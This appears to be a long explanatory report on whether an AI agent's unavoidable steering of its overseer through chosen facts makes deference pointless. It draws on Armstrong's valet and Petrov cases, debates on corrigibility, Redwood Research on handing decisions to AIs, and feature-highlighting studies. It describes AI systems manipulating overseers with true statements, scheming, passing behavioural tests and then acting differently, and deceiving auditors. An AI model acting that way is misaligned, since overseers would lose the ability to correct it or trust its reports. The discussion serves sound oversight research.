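# Whether unavoidable summary steering makes deference to human overseers pointless

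## What the question is and why every summary steers

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person checks what an AI system is about to do and can stop it. In a common arrangement, the AI system (the *agent*) proposes an action, writes a short summary of it, and waits for a person (the *overseer*) to read the summary and approve or refuse. In this report, *deference* is the agent's practice of putting a decision to the overseer and abiding by the answer, and a *veto* is the overseer's power to refuse.

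Many programmers see AI deference in their daily work. By default, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code used to ask its user before running a command or changing a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that after enough requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic review the default on several plans and reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approved 97% of the requests.

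A programmer can read a single command, but many decisions rest on far more material than an overseer can take in, so the agent has to choose what to tell her. Its summary pushes her towards one answer, whichever true facts it picks. Some people conclude that asking her is pointless, because relying on her approval is only an indirect way of trusting the agent's values.

### Why anyone wants an agent to defer

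An agent can be wrong about the world or about what people want. Suppose an agent proposes that a firm move its customer records to a cheaper hosting company. It may have worked from an old price list, or it may have assumed that the manager wants to save money when she would gladly pay more to avoid a day's outage. Carey and Everitt, in *Human Control* (2023), give much the same reasons for wanting an overseer who can correct an AI system, since there may be errors in its beliefs, objective or behaviour. Paul Christiano goes further in *Corrigibility* (2017). He wants systems that help him find out whether he built the right AI, keep him informed about its behaviour, and help him make better decisions and clarify his own preferences.

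*Corrigibility* is an agent's disposition to let people correct it or shut it down without undermining or manipulating them. Under the standard definition, which Nate Soares and colleagues gave in 2015 and Carey and Everitt quote, a corrigible agent at least tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not try to deceive or manipulate its programmers. It also tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and preserves the programmers' ability to shut it down even as it builds new systems. Summaries make the clause on manipulation hard to apply. Carey and Everitt's own short version has the agent follow instructions "without inappropriately influencing" the overseer, but every summary influences the overseer in some way, and it is hard to say which influence is appropriate.

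When should an agent hand a decision over? Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, worked out a mathematical answer for an idealised learner, one that would need far too much computation to run in practice. The learner holds many rival models of the world, each with a probability, and earns rewards between 0 and 1. It takes the most probable models until they cover more than a fixed share of its belief, say 95%. Then it looks for the plan that does best under whichever of those models is worst for the plan. Call the expected reward in that worst case Y. Next the agent draws at random, in proportion to its beliefs, one model of the world and one model of how its human *mentor* behaves, and works out the expected reward X if the mentor were in charge. It also draws a random positive number Z, and it defers if

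X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0.

In an example Cohen and Hutter give, Y is 0.3, X is 0.8 and Z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, so the agent defers one time in four. If its worst plausible case is worth nothing, it always defers. Provided the true world and the mentor's true behaviour are among the models it considers, the agent's long-run results approach or exceed the mentor's, while the probability of asking falls towards zero.

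This mentor needs no summary, because he picks the action himself when the agent defers. An overseer who has to judge someone else's plan is in a worse position. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if he would never have taken those actions himself.

### Five facts out of forty

Showing the overseer everything would not remove the need for summaries. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe what the overseer of a current agent would have to follow: reasoning traces, the agent's choice of tools and the inputs it gives them, changing plans, and exchanges between modules, all arriving faster than anyone can review them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long chain, and recommends human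 decisions at set points instead. At each point, somebody must summarize the earlier steps, and usually the agent does it. Mitchell and colleagues complain that developers build these systems to choose how their own work is presented.

Say that 40 facts bear on the move to the new hosting company, and that the manager will read five. The number of ways to choose five facts from 40 is

(40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 658,008,

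and if order matters as well, the count rises to 78,960,960. Every one of these summaries is true. Now suppose that 20 facts speak for the move and 20 against, all of equal weight, and that the manager takes what she reads at face value and goes with the majority. Exactly half of the 658,008 selections bring a yes and half bring a no. A lopsided case leaves room too. With five facts for the move and 35 against, 6,126 selections still contain at least three favourable facts, and a manager who read one of those would approve a move that the full list condemns.

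Even with good intentions, the agent cannot avoid steering the manager. In the even case, no selection of five facts is balanced, since five split three to two at best. With room for six, the agent can give three from each side, but it must still decide which three, in what order and in what words. If it drew the facts by lot, the selection would still push the manager one way or the other, though nobody would have chosen the direction.

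*Summary steering* is the effect that the choice, order and wording of true statements has on the overseer's decision, whether or not anyone intends it. It does not always change the decision. If no more than two of the 40 facts count against the move, any five will contain a majority in favour, but people worry about closer decisions than that. A manager who asked why the agent had chosen these five facts would also be harder to steer than one who only counted them.

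### Steering without lies and without a plan

Steering is not lying, since all 658,008 selections are true, and it need not be manipulation either. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, counts technically true statements and "selective emphasis" as deception when the model uses them to create a false impression. It defines manipulation as the attempt to influence people by illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency. Both definitions depend on what the model attempts, so an agent could avoid deception and manipulation and still steer in every summary it writes.

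Wei Dai described how this might happen in a comment on Stuart Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018). In his example, an honest AI offers to explain the arguments for and against some value. Its understanding of moral philosophy is biased, so it overrates certain kinds of argument, and in trying to make the arguments easy to follow, it unintentionally makes them very convincing. The user asks questions, gets honest answers, notices nothing wrong, and ends up with a mistaken value. Armstrong remarked in the same discussion that misleading a person with truthful answers is trivial.

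Language models slant summaries even when nobody has asked them to. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews, then used another model to label each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The label changed between source and summary in 21.86% of cases, and in 5.94% the summary relied markedly on the opening of the source. The four models were small or old, including GPT-3.5-turbo, so we can't infer current systems' rates from these figures, but they show that models can slant summaries without a motive.

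Readers partly adopt a summary's slant. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 278 people judged four products, each with an AI summary of customer reviews and a handful of the reviews themselves. The summary moved attitudes in its own direction by an average of 0.64 points on a five-point scale. The shift was about 0.89 points for people who saw the summary before any review, and about 0.39 for people who had already read the reviews. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summary, even where the summary had moved them more.

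The researchers, however, produced opposite versions of each summary by reversing the judgements in Amazon's real one, so many of the statements were false. The experiment therefore measures the effect of slanted summaries in general rather than the effect of selecting among true facts. That effect was also limited, as the summary did not change the person's attitude in about half of all cases.

### The argument that deference is pointless

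Armstrong came to his doubts by way of thought experiments, one of them about a valet who picks photo albums for a billionaire. Without the stories, the argument for pointlessness runs like this:

1. The overseer knows nothing about the case except what the summary tells her.
2. The agent can predict which verdict each possible summary will bring.
3. So in choosing the summary, the agent chooses the verdict.
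4. So the outcome depends only on the agent's values, and the overseer's answer adds nothing.

The argument assumes, without saying so, that the agent may write any true summary it likes and that at least one true summary leads to each verdict. Its last step is also slightly imprecise, because the outcome depends on the agent's beliefs as well as its values. An agent with excellent values and an old price list will get the wrong verdict from the manager. Correcting this step strengthens the case against oversight, because the manager was there to catch that kind of mistake.

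Even if an agent predicts the verdicts and doesn't use the predictions, it still picks the facts by some rule, and if the premises hold, that rule settles the verdict. Whether it uses the predictions still matters, because that separates a trustworthy agent from a scheming one. Christiano drew a similar distinction in reply to Armstrong when he suggested asking what the AI is trying to achieve in a conversation, and not only what the person ends up concluding.

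People who think deference is worthwhile have three replies, each denying a different part of the argument. The first is that the agent can't always predict the overseer's verdict, because she keeps her own judgement and *private information*, including knowledge of what she wants, and so will sometimes catch an error that the agent did not foresee. The second is that she isn't limited to what the summary tells her, because she can consult several independent summarizers, or opposed ones, as in the debates that researchers have staged before human and AI judges. The third rejects the unstated assumption that the agent may write any true summary it likes, because the overseer can impose a *reporting format*, a rule fixed beforehand on what a report must contain or what evidence she will accept.

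### What the overseer's say is worth

Whether any of these replies succeeds is a question of degree, and it needs a measure. The *value of the overseer's say* is the expected result when the overseer decides after reading the summary, minus the expected result when the agent decides alone:

value of the overseer's say = E[result if the overseer decides] − E[result if the agent decides alone].

If deference is pointless, this difference is zero. Suppose an agent has 100 proposals, of which 90 are good and worth 1 each, and ten are bad and worth −5 each. If the agent decides alone, it carries out all of them, for a total of 90 − 50 = 40. If an overseer approves everything, the total is also 40, so her say is worth nothing. If she stops six of the bad proposals and, by mistake, nine of the good ones, the total is 81 − 20 = 61, and her say is worth 21. If she refuses half of each kind, the total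 is 45 − 25 = 20, and her say is worth −20.

We cannot work out this number from approval rates. The 97% approval rate among Claude Code's users could mean that they review carefully and most requests are safe, or that they click without reading. Anthropic also found that automatic review matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, but that comparison did not include an agent with no review at all.

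Corrigibility does not guarantee that oversight helps, either. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that corrigibility and net benefit are logically independent: in a one-step model, an agent can meet the conditions for corrigibility and do harm on average, or violate them and do good on average. Net benefit here means an average result above zero, not an improvement on what the agent would achieve alone. But the overseer who approves everything shows that corrigibility can fail to bring a benefit on either measure, because her agent does the same things whether or not it waits for permission.

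To show that corrigibility leads to benefit, Nayebi has to assume, among other things, a *vigilant* overseer. She refuses whenever stopping has the better expected result, given what she has seen, what the agent has told her, and how the agent decides what to tell her. That is a demanding standard for a manager who has five facts in front of her.

Even if people's decisions did nothing to improve outcomes, people could still have a right to decide some matters for themselves. Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's choices within their own purview, even choices that may harm them. Carey and Everitt arrive at the same distinction mathematically. They write that if an AI system already had the human's true utility function, instruction would be unnecessary, or at least much less useful. Instruction could still help with what they call non-obstruction, which concerns whether the system would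 keep serving people who changed their minds. In one of their examples, a chatbot manipulates its user and then does the reverse of what the user asks, yet it shuts down whenever the user needs it to shut down. The results are unobjectionable, but the user is plainly not in control.

An overseer can also keep the right to decide without controlling the decision. Aghion and Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision and depends on who has the information. In their model, a poorly informed boss does best to rubber-stamp the subordinate's proposal. If the argument for pointlessness is sound, an overseer who relies on the agent's summary is in the same position, with formal authority over a decision that the agent effectively controls.

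## Petrov, the photo albums and the argument that oversight becomes trust in the agent

Stuart Armstrong set out his doubts in April 2018 with a story about a valet. The valet's employer, an ageing billionaire, wants to write a will dividing his money among his grandnephews. He asks the valet for the family photo albums to look through while he decides. He doesn't have time for all of them, so the valet can change the will by putting a few good or bad photos of one grandnephew on top.

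A valet who does this on purpose is manipulating the billionaire, and Armstrong finds it easy to say what the valet should do instead. The valet could bring a representative cross-section of the photos. Better still, he could ask what the billionaire wants to judge his grandnephews by, and choose photos relevant to that.

This advice stops working once the billionaire is unclear or mistaken about his own wishes. Suppose he says he cares only whether the grandnephews were kind and considerate, but the valet knows that he also values flattery and would admit it after a little coaxing. Should the valet coax him? If not, should he still pick photos with flattery in mind? And what if he could get this true admission only through conversational tricks that most people would call manipulative? Armstrong then makes the billionaire partly senile. The old man wants the will he would have written in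 his prime, but he underestimates his mental decline and misremembers his younger self. A valet who wants to keep him in control has to choose whether to follow the billionaire as he is now, as he was in his prime, or as he wrongly remembers himself.

In a further variation, the billionaire is leaving his money to charity. He has only a few vague ideas about what makes a charity good, and he asks the valet to teach him. The valet can dwell on administrative costs, tell moving stories, or talk mostly about health, animals or development, and any of these would fit something the billionaire already half believes. The valet is now shaping the standard by which the billionaire will judge, as well as his verdict. A manager who has never had to weigh a saving against the risk of an outage is in much the same position as the billionaire when an agent asks her to approve a new hosting company.

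### Two introductions for Petrov

In September 2018 Armstrong published a harder case, in which the agent can't escape the choice by declining to answer. It gives an AI assistant to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged an alarm about incoming American missiles to be false. Petrov is tracking what look like missiles, finds the attack pattern unlikely, and has decided not to inform his superiors. When the assistant asks whether he needs advice, he requests documentation on malfunctions in computer detection. Only a few minutes remain, so it matters what he reads first. The assistant can predict that he will warn his superiors, and perhaps set off a nuclear war, if it starts him on introductory text A, but that he won't warn them if it starts him on text B.

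Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped define corrigibility, had pointed out to Armstrong that a corrigible agent may sometimes have to say that no corrigible action exists. Armstrong designed the Petrov case so that saying this would not avoid the problem. If the assistant says it cannot answer, the exchange will have disrupted Petrov's thinking, and he will warn his superiors. If it had never spoken, he would have kept to his decision.

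An assistant that hands over B because B leaves Petrov where he was before the interruption is choosing the text for the verdict it leads to. This also makes Petrov's request pointless, since he asked for the documentation to find out whether he should change his mind.

One person who discussed the case proposed that the assistant instead predict what Petrov would have told it to do if someone had described the situation to him on a quiet day. Another noted that Petrov would learn nothing from "I can't answer", but could use a report that the available texts are inconclusive, since a cautious officer would take it as a reason to suspect a glitch. Rohin Shah had made a similar suggestion in response to Armstrong's valet story, that the AI should ideally list all the ways it could see the billionaire being convinced and ask which of them he endorsed. If Petrov learned that his decision depended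 on which introduction he read first, he might well distrust both. The assistant would still have to word this disclosure, and in Armstrong's set-up it could predict the effect of each wording, but Petrov would at least know that he could be steered.

### Why Armstrong thinks deference adds little

Forbidding bad techniques won't make an AI safe to listen to if it can bring a person to the same verdict by more agreeable means. Tricking people, threatening them, abusing them emotionally and feeding them slanted or incorrect information are all plainly wrong, and Armstrong thinks an AI could learn from examples to avoid them. But if it could convince anyone of anything in a gentle and enjoyable hour of conversation, no list of forbidden techniques would be complete.

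So Armstrong wants to judge the agent by outcomes, comparing what it has made the person do, believe and value with an ideal version of the same decision. To make this comparison, the agent has to know the person's true values, or do nearly all the work of establishing them. Armstrong asks why an agent that has done that work shouldn't maximise those values directly. The valet can tell whether his choice of photos has misled the billionaire only if he knows what the billionaire values, and in that case he could write the will himself.

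A participant in another discussion arrived at the middle step of this argument by considering honesty. Any statement will move some of a listener's expectations towards the truth and others away from it, so nobody can avoid misleading her altogether. An agent can at most avoid misleading her in ways she considers important, and to do that it has to know what she considers important.

The hour of pleasant conversation is only an assumption, though. A billionaire who remembers that one grandnephew stole from him may leave that grandnephew nothing, whatever photos he sees, and where an agent's ability to persuade is limited, banning the worst techniques does protect people. The final step also overlooks a possibility that Armstrong himself allows, that an agent might know a person's values only conditionally. It might know that the billionaire should value whatever is hidden in a certain safe,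 without knowing what the safe contains. If only the billionaire can open the safe, the agent has to ask him, and his answer may be very useful. Deference becomes pointless only when the agent has nothing left to learn from the person, a difficulty known as the problem of fully updated deference.

Armstrong does not want to give up on corrigibility either. He was working on several partial measures. Developers might make an agent indifferent, so that it has no motive to manipulate people in certain ways, or train it to give accurate and informative answers. They might learn to recognise and counter it when a person's decision is being rigged, or use adversarial agents to reveal the "hidden dark secrets" of an outcome. He expects these measures at best to turn manipulation from a goal-directed process into a random walk. Still, he compares them to training wheels and thinks they can help in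 practice while people use AI systems as advisers in working towards a proper account of human values.

### Choosing the text without regard to the verdict

Paul Christiano, whose plan for safe AI relied on corrigibility, disagreed that we must judge an agent either by a list of techniques or by where the person ends up. He replied that Petrov has views about what makes an introduction good. Petrov wants it to make true claims, get to the point quickly, and engage his sympathies only in ways he endorses. The assistant should give him the text that does best by those standards. It should not work backwards from what Petrov will do after reading A or B. Petrov doesn't choose his own reading that way, since he wouldn't need to read anything if he already knew which verdict he wanted.

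Another participant in the discussion explained why this might be enough even for an assistant that foresees the verdict. Many people believe that we make real choices even if someone who knew everything about us could predict them. If they are right, Petrov's choice is still real when the assistant only predicts it. He loses part of his choice only if the prediction influences which text he gets, because the assistant is then choosing between a future in which he warns his superiors and one in which he doesn't.

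Armstrong objected that Petrov's standards for texts are no more settled than his other wishes. Perhaps Petrov cares about both human survival and loyalty, and has never had to choose between them. Armstrong thinks people's preferences about how to deliberate are probably even less consistent, and that hardly anyone except a few philosophers has preferences about those preferences. Suppose text A is more thorough and text B gets to the point sooner. If Petrov has no settled view on which matters more, the assistant has to decide for him, and that decision also determines whether he sends the warning.

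Armstrong also doubted that the verdict would be Petrov's own merely because the assistant ignored what it would be. Accidents of presentation might push a person's views in varying directions, as in a *random walk*, or some hidden tendency in the definition of a good text might push them the same way every time. With so much at stake, he preferred that the assistant take the outcome into account. Following a procedure because it sounds good, without considering where it leads, reminded him of many failed approaches to AI safety.

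Christiano answered that people often think about a problem without knowing the answer in advance, yet their conclusion isn't random, because by thinking harder they push themselves towards the right answer. Armstrong attributed the remaining disagreement to intuition.

### What is left when nobody aims at a verdict

Suppose the manager reads five facts out of 40 and goes with the majority, and the agent picks those five at random, so that her verdict plays no part in the choice. The proposals are again 90 good ones worth 1 each and ten bad ones worth −5 each, so they are worth 40 in total if the agent decides alone.

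Suppose the cases are clear, with 30 of the 40 facts in favour of each good proposal and ten in favour of each bad one. Then 599,256 of the 658,008 possible selections, or 91%, have a majority of facts pointing the right way. The manager approves about 82 of the good proposals and about one of the bad ones. The total rises to 77.5, so her say is worth 37.5. An agent that wanted approval would instead look for one of the 58,752 selections that make a bad proposal look good. The manager would then approve everything, so her say would be worth nothing.

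The result is very different in close cases. If 21 facts favour each good proposal and 19 favour each bad one, only 55% of the selections point the right way. The manager refuses about 41 good proposals and lets four or five bad ones through. The total falls to about 27, which is 13 lower than if she had no say.

How much harm the steering does when nobody aims it therefore depends on how close the case is. In clear cases, the facts mostly determine the manager's decision, whichever five she happens to read. The agent needs to know her values only well enough to draw up the list of 40, so Armstrong requires it to know too much in these cases. In close cases, his random walk is a fair description, and because most of the proposals were good to begin with, the manager would do better to approve them all without reading them.

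But few people would want a summary of randomly chosen facts, and an agent that picks the most instructive ones is again relying on its own judgement. If it made the ten bad proposals because it overrates savings, it will also overrate facts about savings when it decides what the manager most needs to know. If every proposal has at least five such facts in its favour, she reads those five each time and approves everything. Her oversight is then as worthless as if the agent had manipulated her. Wei Dai's honest AI with the biased grasp of moral philosophy would fail its user in the same way, because the mistake behind the advice also shapes the explanation. Christiano's proposal helps only as far as the manager's own standards, rather than the agent's idea of them, determine what she reads. If she has told the agent to begin with anything that could cause an outage, its bias towards savings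 does less damage.

### Questioning the agent

The manager can't tell from a single summary whether her agent ignores the verdict, because any selection a manipulative agent might choose could also have come up in a random draw.

In response to Armstrong's valet story, Christiano suggested asking the AI what it is trying to achieve in a conversation. If it answers that it wants him to believe X, he can explain that he doesn't want it to influence his beliefs in this way, and a corrigible AI will change its behaviour. If it gives a misleading answer, he can ask related questions, and he expects to notice that the answers don't fit together. To keep them consistent, the AI would have to tell many elaborate lies, which is a far more brazen failure than slanting one conversation. He hoped that after a series of such tests we would know that the AI was either behaving corrigibly or running a sophisticated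 deception, and not doing something in between.

Armstrong thought this a better version of corrigibility than any he had seen, but he argued that the AI could pass the test by replying that it is trying to allow the billionaire to write his will to the best of his abilities, as its programming specifies. That reply, he wrote, "wouldn't even be a lie". He also thought this version would help little in cases like the charities, where the AI has to determine what the billionaire prefers.

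Asking the agent about its aims helps even less when its bias is honest. The agent that overrates savings will truthfully say that it chose the facts it thought most instructive, and its answers will be consistent. The manager would do better to ask about the hosting company. If she asks how often its servers went down last year, an honest agent has to give her a fact it left out of its summary, but to ask that she must already suspect that outages matter.

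Shah thought corrigibility depends on the AI's motives. In his view, an AI that steers the billionaire towards administrative costs is corrigible if it does so because it has noticed how frugal he is, and incorrigible if it does so because administrative costs make charities easier for the AI to evaluate. The two conversations could be identical, and the same charity would get the money. The motive still affects what the AI will do on other occasions. Shah acknowledged that nobody had a good way to test for bad motives, but he thought the problem was tractable.

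Behaviour may be easier to test. One participant in the Petrov discussion observed that if an agent ignores some piece of information, people can predict what it will do even if they don't have that information. So developers could have an agent summarise the same file twice, once for each of two overseers who know equally much but react to the facts in opposite ways. If the agent takes no account of the overseers' verdicts, the two summaries should match. However, an agent that recognised the test could pass it and behave differently afterwards, and the agent that overrates savings would pass without trying.

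### Bad plans that people honestly approve

Charlie Steiner describes another way an AI can keep steering people without a motive to do so. He argues that true statements in the right order can convince people of too many things, even if the AI presenting them has no manipulative thought. This is a problem even for a safety arrangement that sounds appealing, in which people give an AI detailed feedback, learn honestly what its plans would lead to, and have the final say. If developers train a system on human approval, or keep whichever version people approve of most, they are selecting for plans and presentations that appeal to people, and the resulting agent could honestly say that it pays no attention to their verdict.

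Steiner compares the plans it would produce to the wish of King Midas, who wanted more gold but didn't think about being able to eat. An overseer might not ask about an effect she would have recognised at once as important. She might judge a plan by respectable measures that leave out much of what people care about, or become so invested in it that she explains its problems away. Other plans are indirect. They include a step such as learning more about the world and then using some procedure to decide what to do next, so whoever approves one also approves whatever the procedure leads to.

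On Steiner's view, a plan can be bad even if informed people honestly approve of it, because approval is only one kind of evidence about what people value. Other evidence includes how they behave, what they think after healthy reflection, how their community sees the matter, and whether they still approve later. A process that selects for approval today can produce approval that no longer matches this other evidence.

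Steiner calls his own argument a strawman, because no group in AI safety plans to solve deception and then simply optimise for human approval. He also doesn't estimate how often overseers would approve such plans. His argument still shows that the test for a hidden aim has to cover the agent's training as well as its thinking while it writes.

### Small errors that add up

Such mistakes might not matter much if an overseer could correct them as they came to light. Christiano thinks the agent would help with this because corrigibility has a *basin of attraction*: an agent that is corrigible enough will help people find and fix its remaining faults, and so become more corrigible.

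Wei Dai asked whose wishes fix the position of the bowl. If they are the user's original wishes, nothing pulls the agent back once it has honestly convinced him of something wrong. If they are his current wishes, the agent can move the bowl. When it makes a small error about how he would like his views to develop, his views shift slightly, and the changed user then guides the next conversation. Wei Dai feared that such errors could compound into a large drift in values. Many users also have only a vague idea of how they want their views to develop, in which case the agent's own tendencies largely determine the direction.

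Christiano chose the current user, and accepted that the AI would shift that user's values. He wrote that the goal is for the AI to do this in the way the user wants, so that the user is no worse off than if they had reflected alone. A person who deliberates alone can also reach the wrong moral answer, and an AI could share that person's caution about irreversible commitments. Christiano also thought it plausible that new kinds of work, compulsory schooling and declining religion had done more to change people's values without their endorsement than AI will. In the end he agreed with Wei Dai that protection against value drift is a separate problem from corrigibility, but he gave it a lower priority.

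Drift also makes it harder to measure the value of giving an overseer a say. A manager who reviews 100 past decisions may judge them by standards she has picked up from the agent's summaries, and so approve of them again.

### The condition that the overseer acts freely

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes freedom from steering in his definition of corrigibility. His corrigible agent works to empower its *principal*, the person it serves, to "freely fix flaws" in its structure, thoughts and actions. She acts freely if the outside world doesn't constrain her and nothing external manipulates her values or controls what she thinks about so as to rule out certain outcomes. Harms recognizes the difficulty with summaries, and asks whether an AI is manipulating a person if it "simply" feeds her relevant facts that lead her to a decision it can predict.

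In his view, the simplest solution would be an agent that doesn't care what she decides, since nothing it told her could then be an attempt to push her either way. But an indifferent agent wouldn't bother to repair a broken stop button or bring her relevant information, and it might still manipulate her to serve some other goal. Harms therefore wants an agent that tries to work out what she is trying to think about, and at the very least says nothing that impairs her ability to think about it. He counts it as manipulation even if the agent uses only true statements to redirect her attention, so that she is less able to think about certain things than she would otherwise have been. On a strict reading, this rules out almost any five-fact summary, because it draws her attention away from the other 35 facts. Harms has called manipulation the thorniest issue for understanding corrigibility.

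An agent that never manipulates on purpose might still leave its overseer poorly equipped to decide. *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* points out that it would take a more detailed argument to show that the absence of intentional manipulation is enough for people to give adequate instructions. Even Harms's stricter condition doesn't guarantee better results. He accepts that people may use their power to make bad choices, and he counts tricking someone into a better choice as manipulation. His condition therefore protects the overseer's right to decide, but doesn't ensure that she decides better than the agent would. In an October 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Harms said that essentially no empirical work had followed his proposal, with no benchmarks, training runs or papers testing it in practice.

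### Handing decisions to AI systems outright

If oversight comes down to trust in the agent, it may be better to establish directly when an agent deserves that trust. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Redwood Research, 2026) is about how to do this. In the title, "defer" refers to people leaving decisions to AI systems, the reverse of an agent deferring to its overseer. Redwood Research considers letting AIs do virtually all the work of developing safer successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions, for reasons that have little to do with summaries. It expects people who keep decisions to themselves to become less and less competitive as AI systems improve, and it thinks that beyond some level of capability nobody could control the systems anyway.

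A handover requires AIs that aren't scheming against the people who rely on them. They must also be faithful and competent at open-ended, conceptually confusing work that people can't check effectively, and show good judgement in fields that provide little feedback. Redwood Research would choose systems only slightly more capable than the task requires, because it expects more capable ones to be harder to align and more likely to scheme. People could also hand over some tasks earlier than others, keeping strategy, for instance, until later systems were fit for it. If the handover starts well, the essay tentatively estimates that the AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks, even with a lead of only a month or so. It also warns that a rushed handover poses huge risks and that having more time would be much better.

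Armstrong asked why an AI that knows our values shouldn't simply maximise them. Redwood Research would stop short of this by keeping its AIs corrigible to some group of people, or to an institution that people ultimately run. People would also keep control of long-run decisions about values, such as how to govern the Earth. Someone who thought a human veto was worthless would have little reason to keep it for these decisions.

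Somebody also has to decide on the handover itself, and will have to rely on a report to do so. The evidence about whether an AI deserves trust would be vast, and Redwood Research hopes to use huge amounts of supervised AI labour to prepare for the handover. It mostly assumes that developers have dealt separately with scheming and with systems that behave differently because they know they are being tested. Steiner imagines what might happen if developers haven't solved these problems. An auditor inspects an AI that has become extremely good at managing its own public relations. Everything seems to go smoothly, and some intriguing details of the AI's plans lead him to reconsider the standards by which he judges them. If an overseer can learn nothing from an agent's summary of one decision, she can't learn anything from its summary of the case for trusting it either, and a mistake about whether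 to trust it would affect every later decision.

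## Well-meant summaries of house data with room for ten facts

An agent that shared its overseer's goals would try to choose the facts that leave her with the most accurate picture of the case, rather than pick them at random. Which facts do that depends on how she interprets them. Guo and Spiess (2026) studied this choice mathematically in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*. Their algorithm has access to everything on file about a case but can show a person only a few items, as when a hiring manager reads parts of an application or a doctor reads parts of a medical record. It copies the items from the file without adding any words, so everything the person reads is true.

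### Naive and sophisticated readers

X is the full list of a case's features, and k is the number of features the reader has room for. A selection rule σ picks, for every possible X, a set of features I = σ(X) with at most k members. The reader sees which features were picked and their values, written X_I. She already knows how often each combination of features occurs in cases of this kind, and uses this to estimate the features left out. Guo and Spiess score the result by a loss, usually the squared distance between her estimates and the truth. The algorithm's designer and the reader both want a rule that minimizes the expected loss.

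A *naive reader* takes the values at face value and ignores why the algorithm chose them. Her belief about the case is

P(X | X_I),

the probability of each X among all cases with these values. A *sophisticated reader* also knows the rule, and considers only those cases in which it would have picked these same features:

P(X | X_I, σ(X) = I).

An example from Guo and Spiess shows how much this can matter. A case has two features, and there is room to show one. The first is 0 or 1, the second is 0 or 9, and all four combinations are equally likely. The algorithm adds the two numbers, then shows the first feature if the sum is odd and the second if it is even.

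| True case | Feature shown | Sophisticated reader's estimate | Naive reader's estimate | Naive reader's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | second = 0 | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0.25 |
| (1, 0) | first = 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 4.5) | 20.25 |
| (0, 9) | first = 0 | (0, 9) | (0, 4.5) | 20.25 |
| (1, 9) | second = 9 | (1, 9) | (0.5, 9) | 0.25 |

A sophisticated reader who sees that the first feature is 1 knows the sum must be odd, so the second feature must be 0. She can work out the hidden number in all four cases, so her error is always 0. A naive reader who sees the same 1 considers 0 and 9 equally likely and guesses 4.5. Her expected squared error under this rule is (20.25 + 0.25) / 2 = 10.25. The best rule for her is to always show the second feature, so that she only has to guess the first, which reduces her expected squared error to 0.25.

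The sophisticated reader's advantage depends on her being right about the rule. Suppose the true case is (1, 9) and the algorithm shows the first feature, contrary to the rule she assumes. She is then certain that the second is 0, and her squared error is 81, four times the naive reader's. Nayebi's vigilant overseer allows for how the agent decides what to tell her, so she runs the same risk if she is wrong about that.

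### How people read a selection

Real readers include both kinds. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) reports an experiment at the University of Bonn in which people estimated the average of six numbers, each drawn from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess. It added numbers from the other side only if there were fewer than three to show. The participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it before they could start.

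In one task, people who had guessed high saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, so their expected average was 70 and the best estimate was (520 + 140) / 6 = 110. The visible numbers average 130. Their mean answer was about 119, while people who saw a 70 in place of each missing number gave a mean answer of about 110.

The 119 combines answers from two groups. About half of the participants answered consistently enough for Enke to identify a stable type, and 87% of these either corrected fully for the missing numbers or ignored them completely. Feedback on earlier answers didn't help. People ignored the missing numbers more often when the visible ones were harder to average, even though the missing ones were no harder to infer. A reminder to think about the missing numbers cut the neglect by about half. The computer in this experiment wasn't programmed to persuade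 anyone, but Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) found in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* that readers also discount too little when the sender has an interest in the answer.

Overseers are usually given summaries because the data is complex, so it seems unwise to count on an overseer being sophisticated. Guo and Spiess recommend designing for the naive reader anyway. A sophisticated reader with accurate beliefs does at least as well as a naive one under any selection rule, so a rule that works for the naive reader works for both. Such a rule is also easier to find, because the algorithm can compare the possible selections for each case separately. With a sophisticated reader, changing what it shows in one case changes what she will infer in others. Guo and Spiess prove that finding the best rule for a sophisticated reader is NP-hard even when there is room for only one feature,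 so no known method is fast in every instance.

### A fixed list and a list for each home

A fixed list of items wastes space on unremarkable facts, though an overseer might still prefer one because an agent can't slant a list that someone drew up in advance. Suppose a home inspection has 100 independent checks, one home in five fails any given check, and the buyer has room for ten results. If she always reads the same ten, she has to guess the other 90, and her expected squared error is 90 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 14.4, compared with 16 if she reads nothing. If an algorithm instead shows her ten checks that this home failed, Guo and Spiess's formulas give an error of about 9.6 for a naive buyer. The error is about 8 for a sophisticated buyer, who knows that the algorithm goes down the list until it has found ten failures and can infer that the home passed every check skipped along the way.

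Guo and Spiess also tried their rules on data about 1,521 owner-occupied homes in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area, taken from the American Housing Survey. Each home has 44 features, including its size, building type, heating system and owner-reported market value. The algorithm may show any of them except the market value, so the reader has to estimate the price and any other features that aren't shown. No people took part; the reader is a formula that computes what a naive person would estimate if she knew the average of every feature and how the features vary together. Half of the loss comes from the error in the price (on a logarithmic scale) and half from errors in the other features. A reader who sees nothing has a loss of 1.

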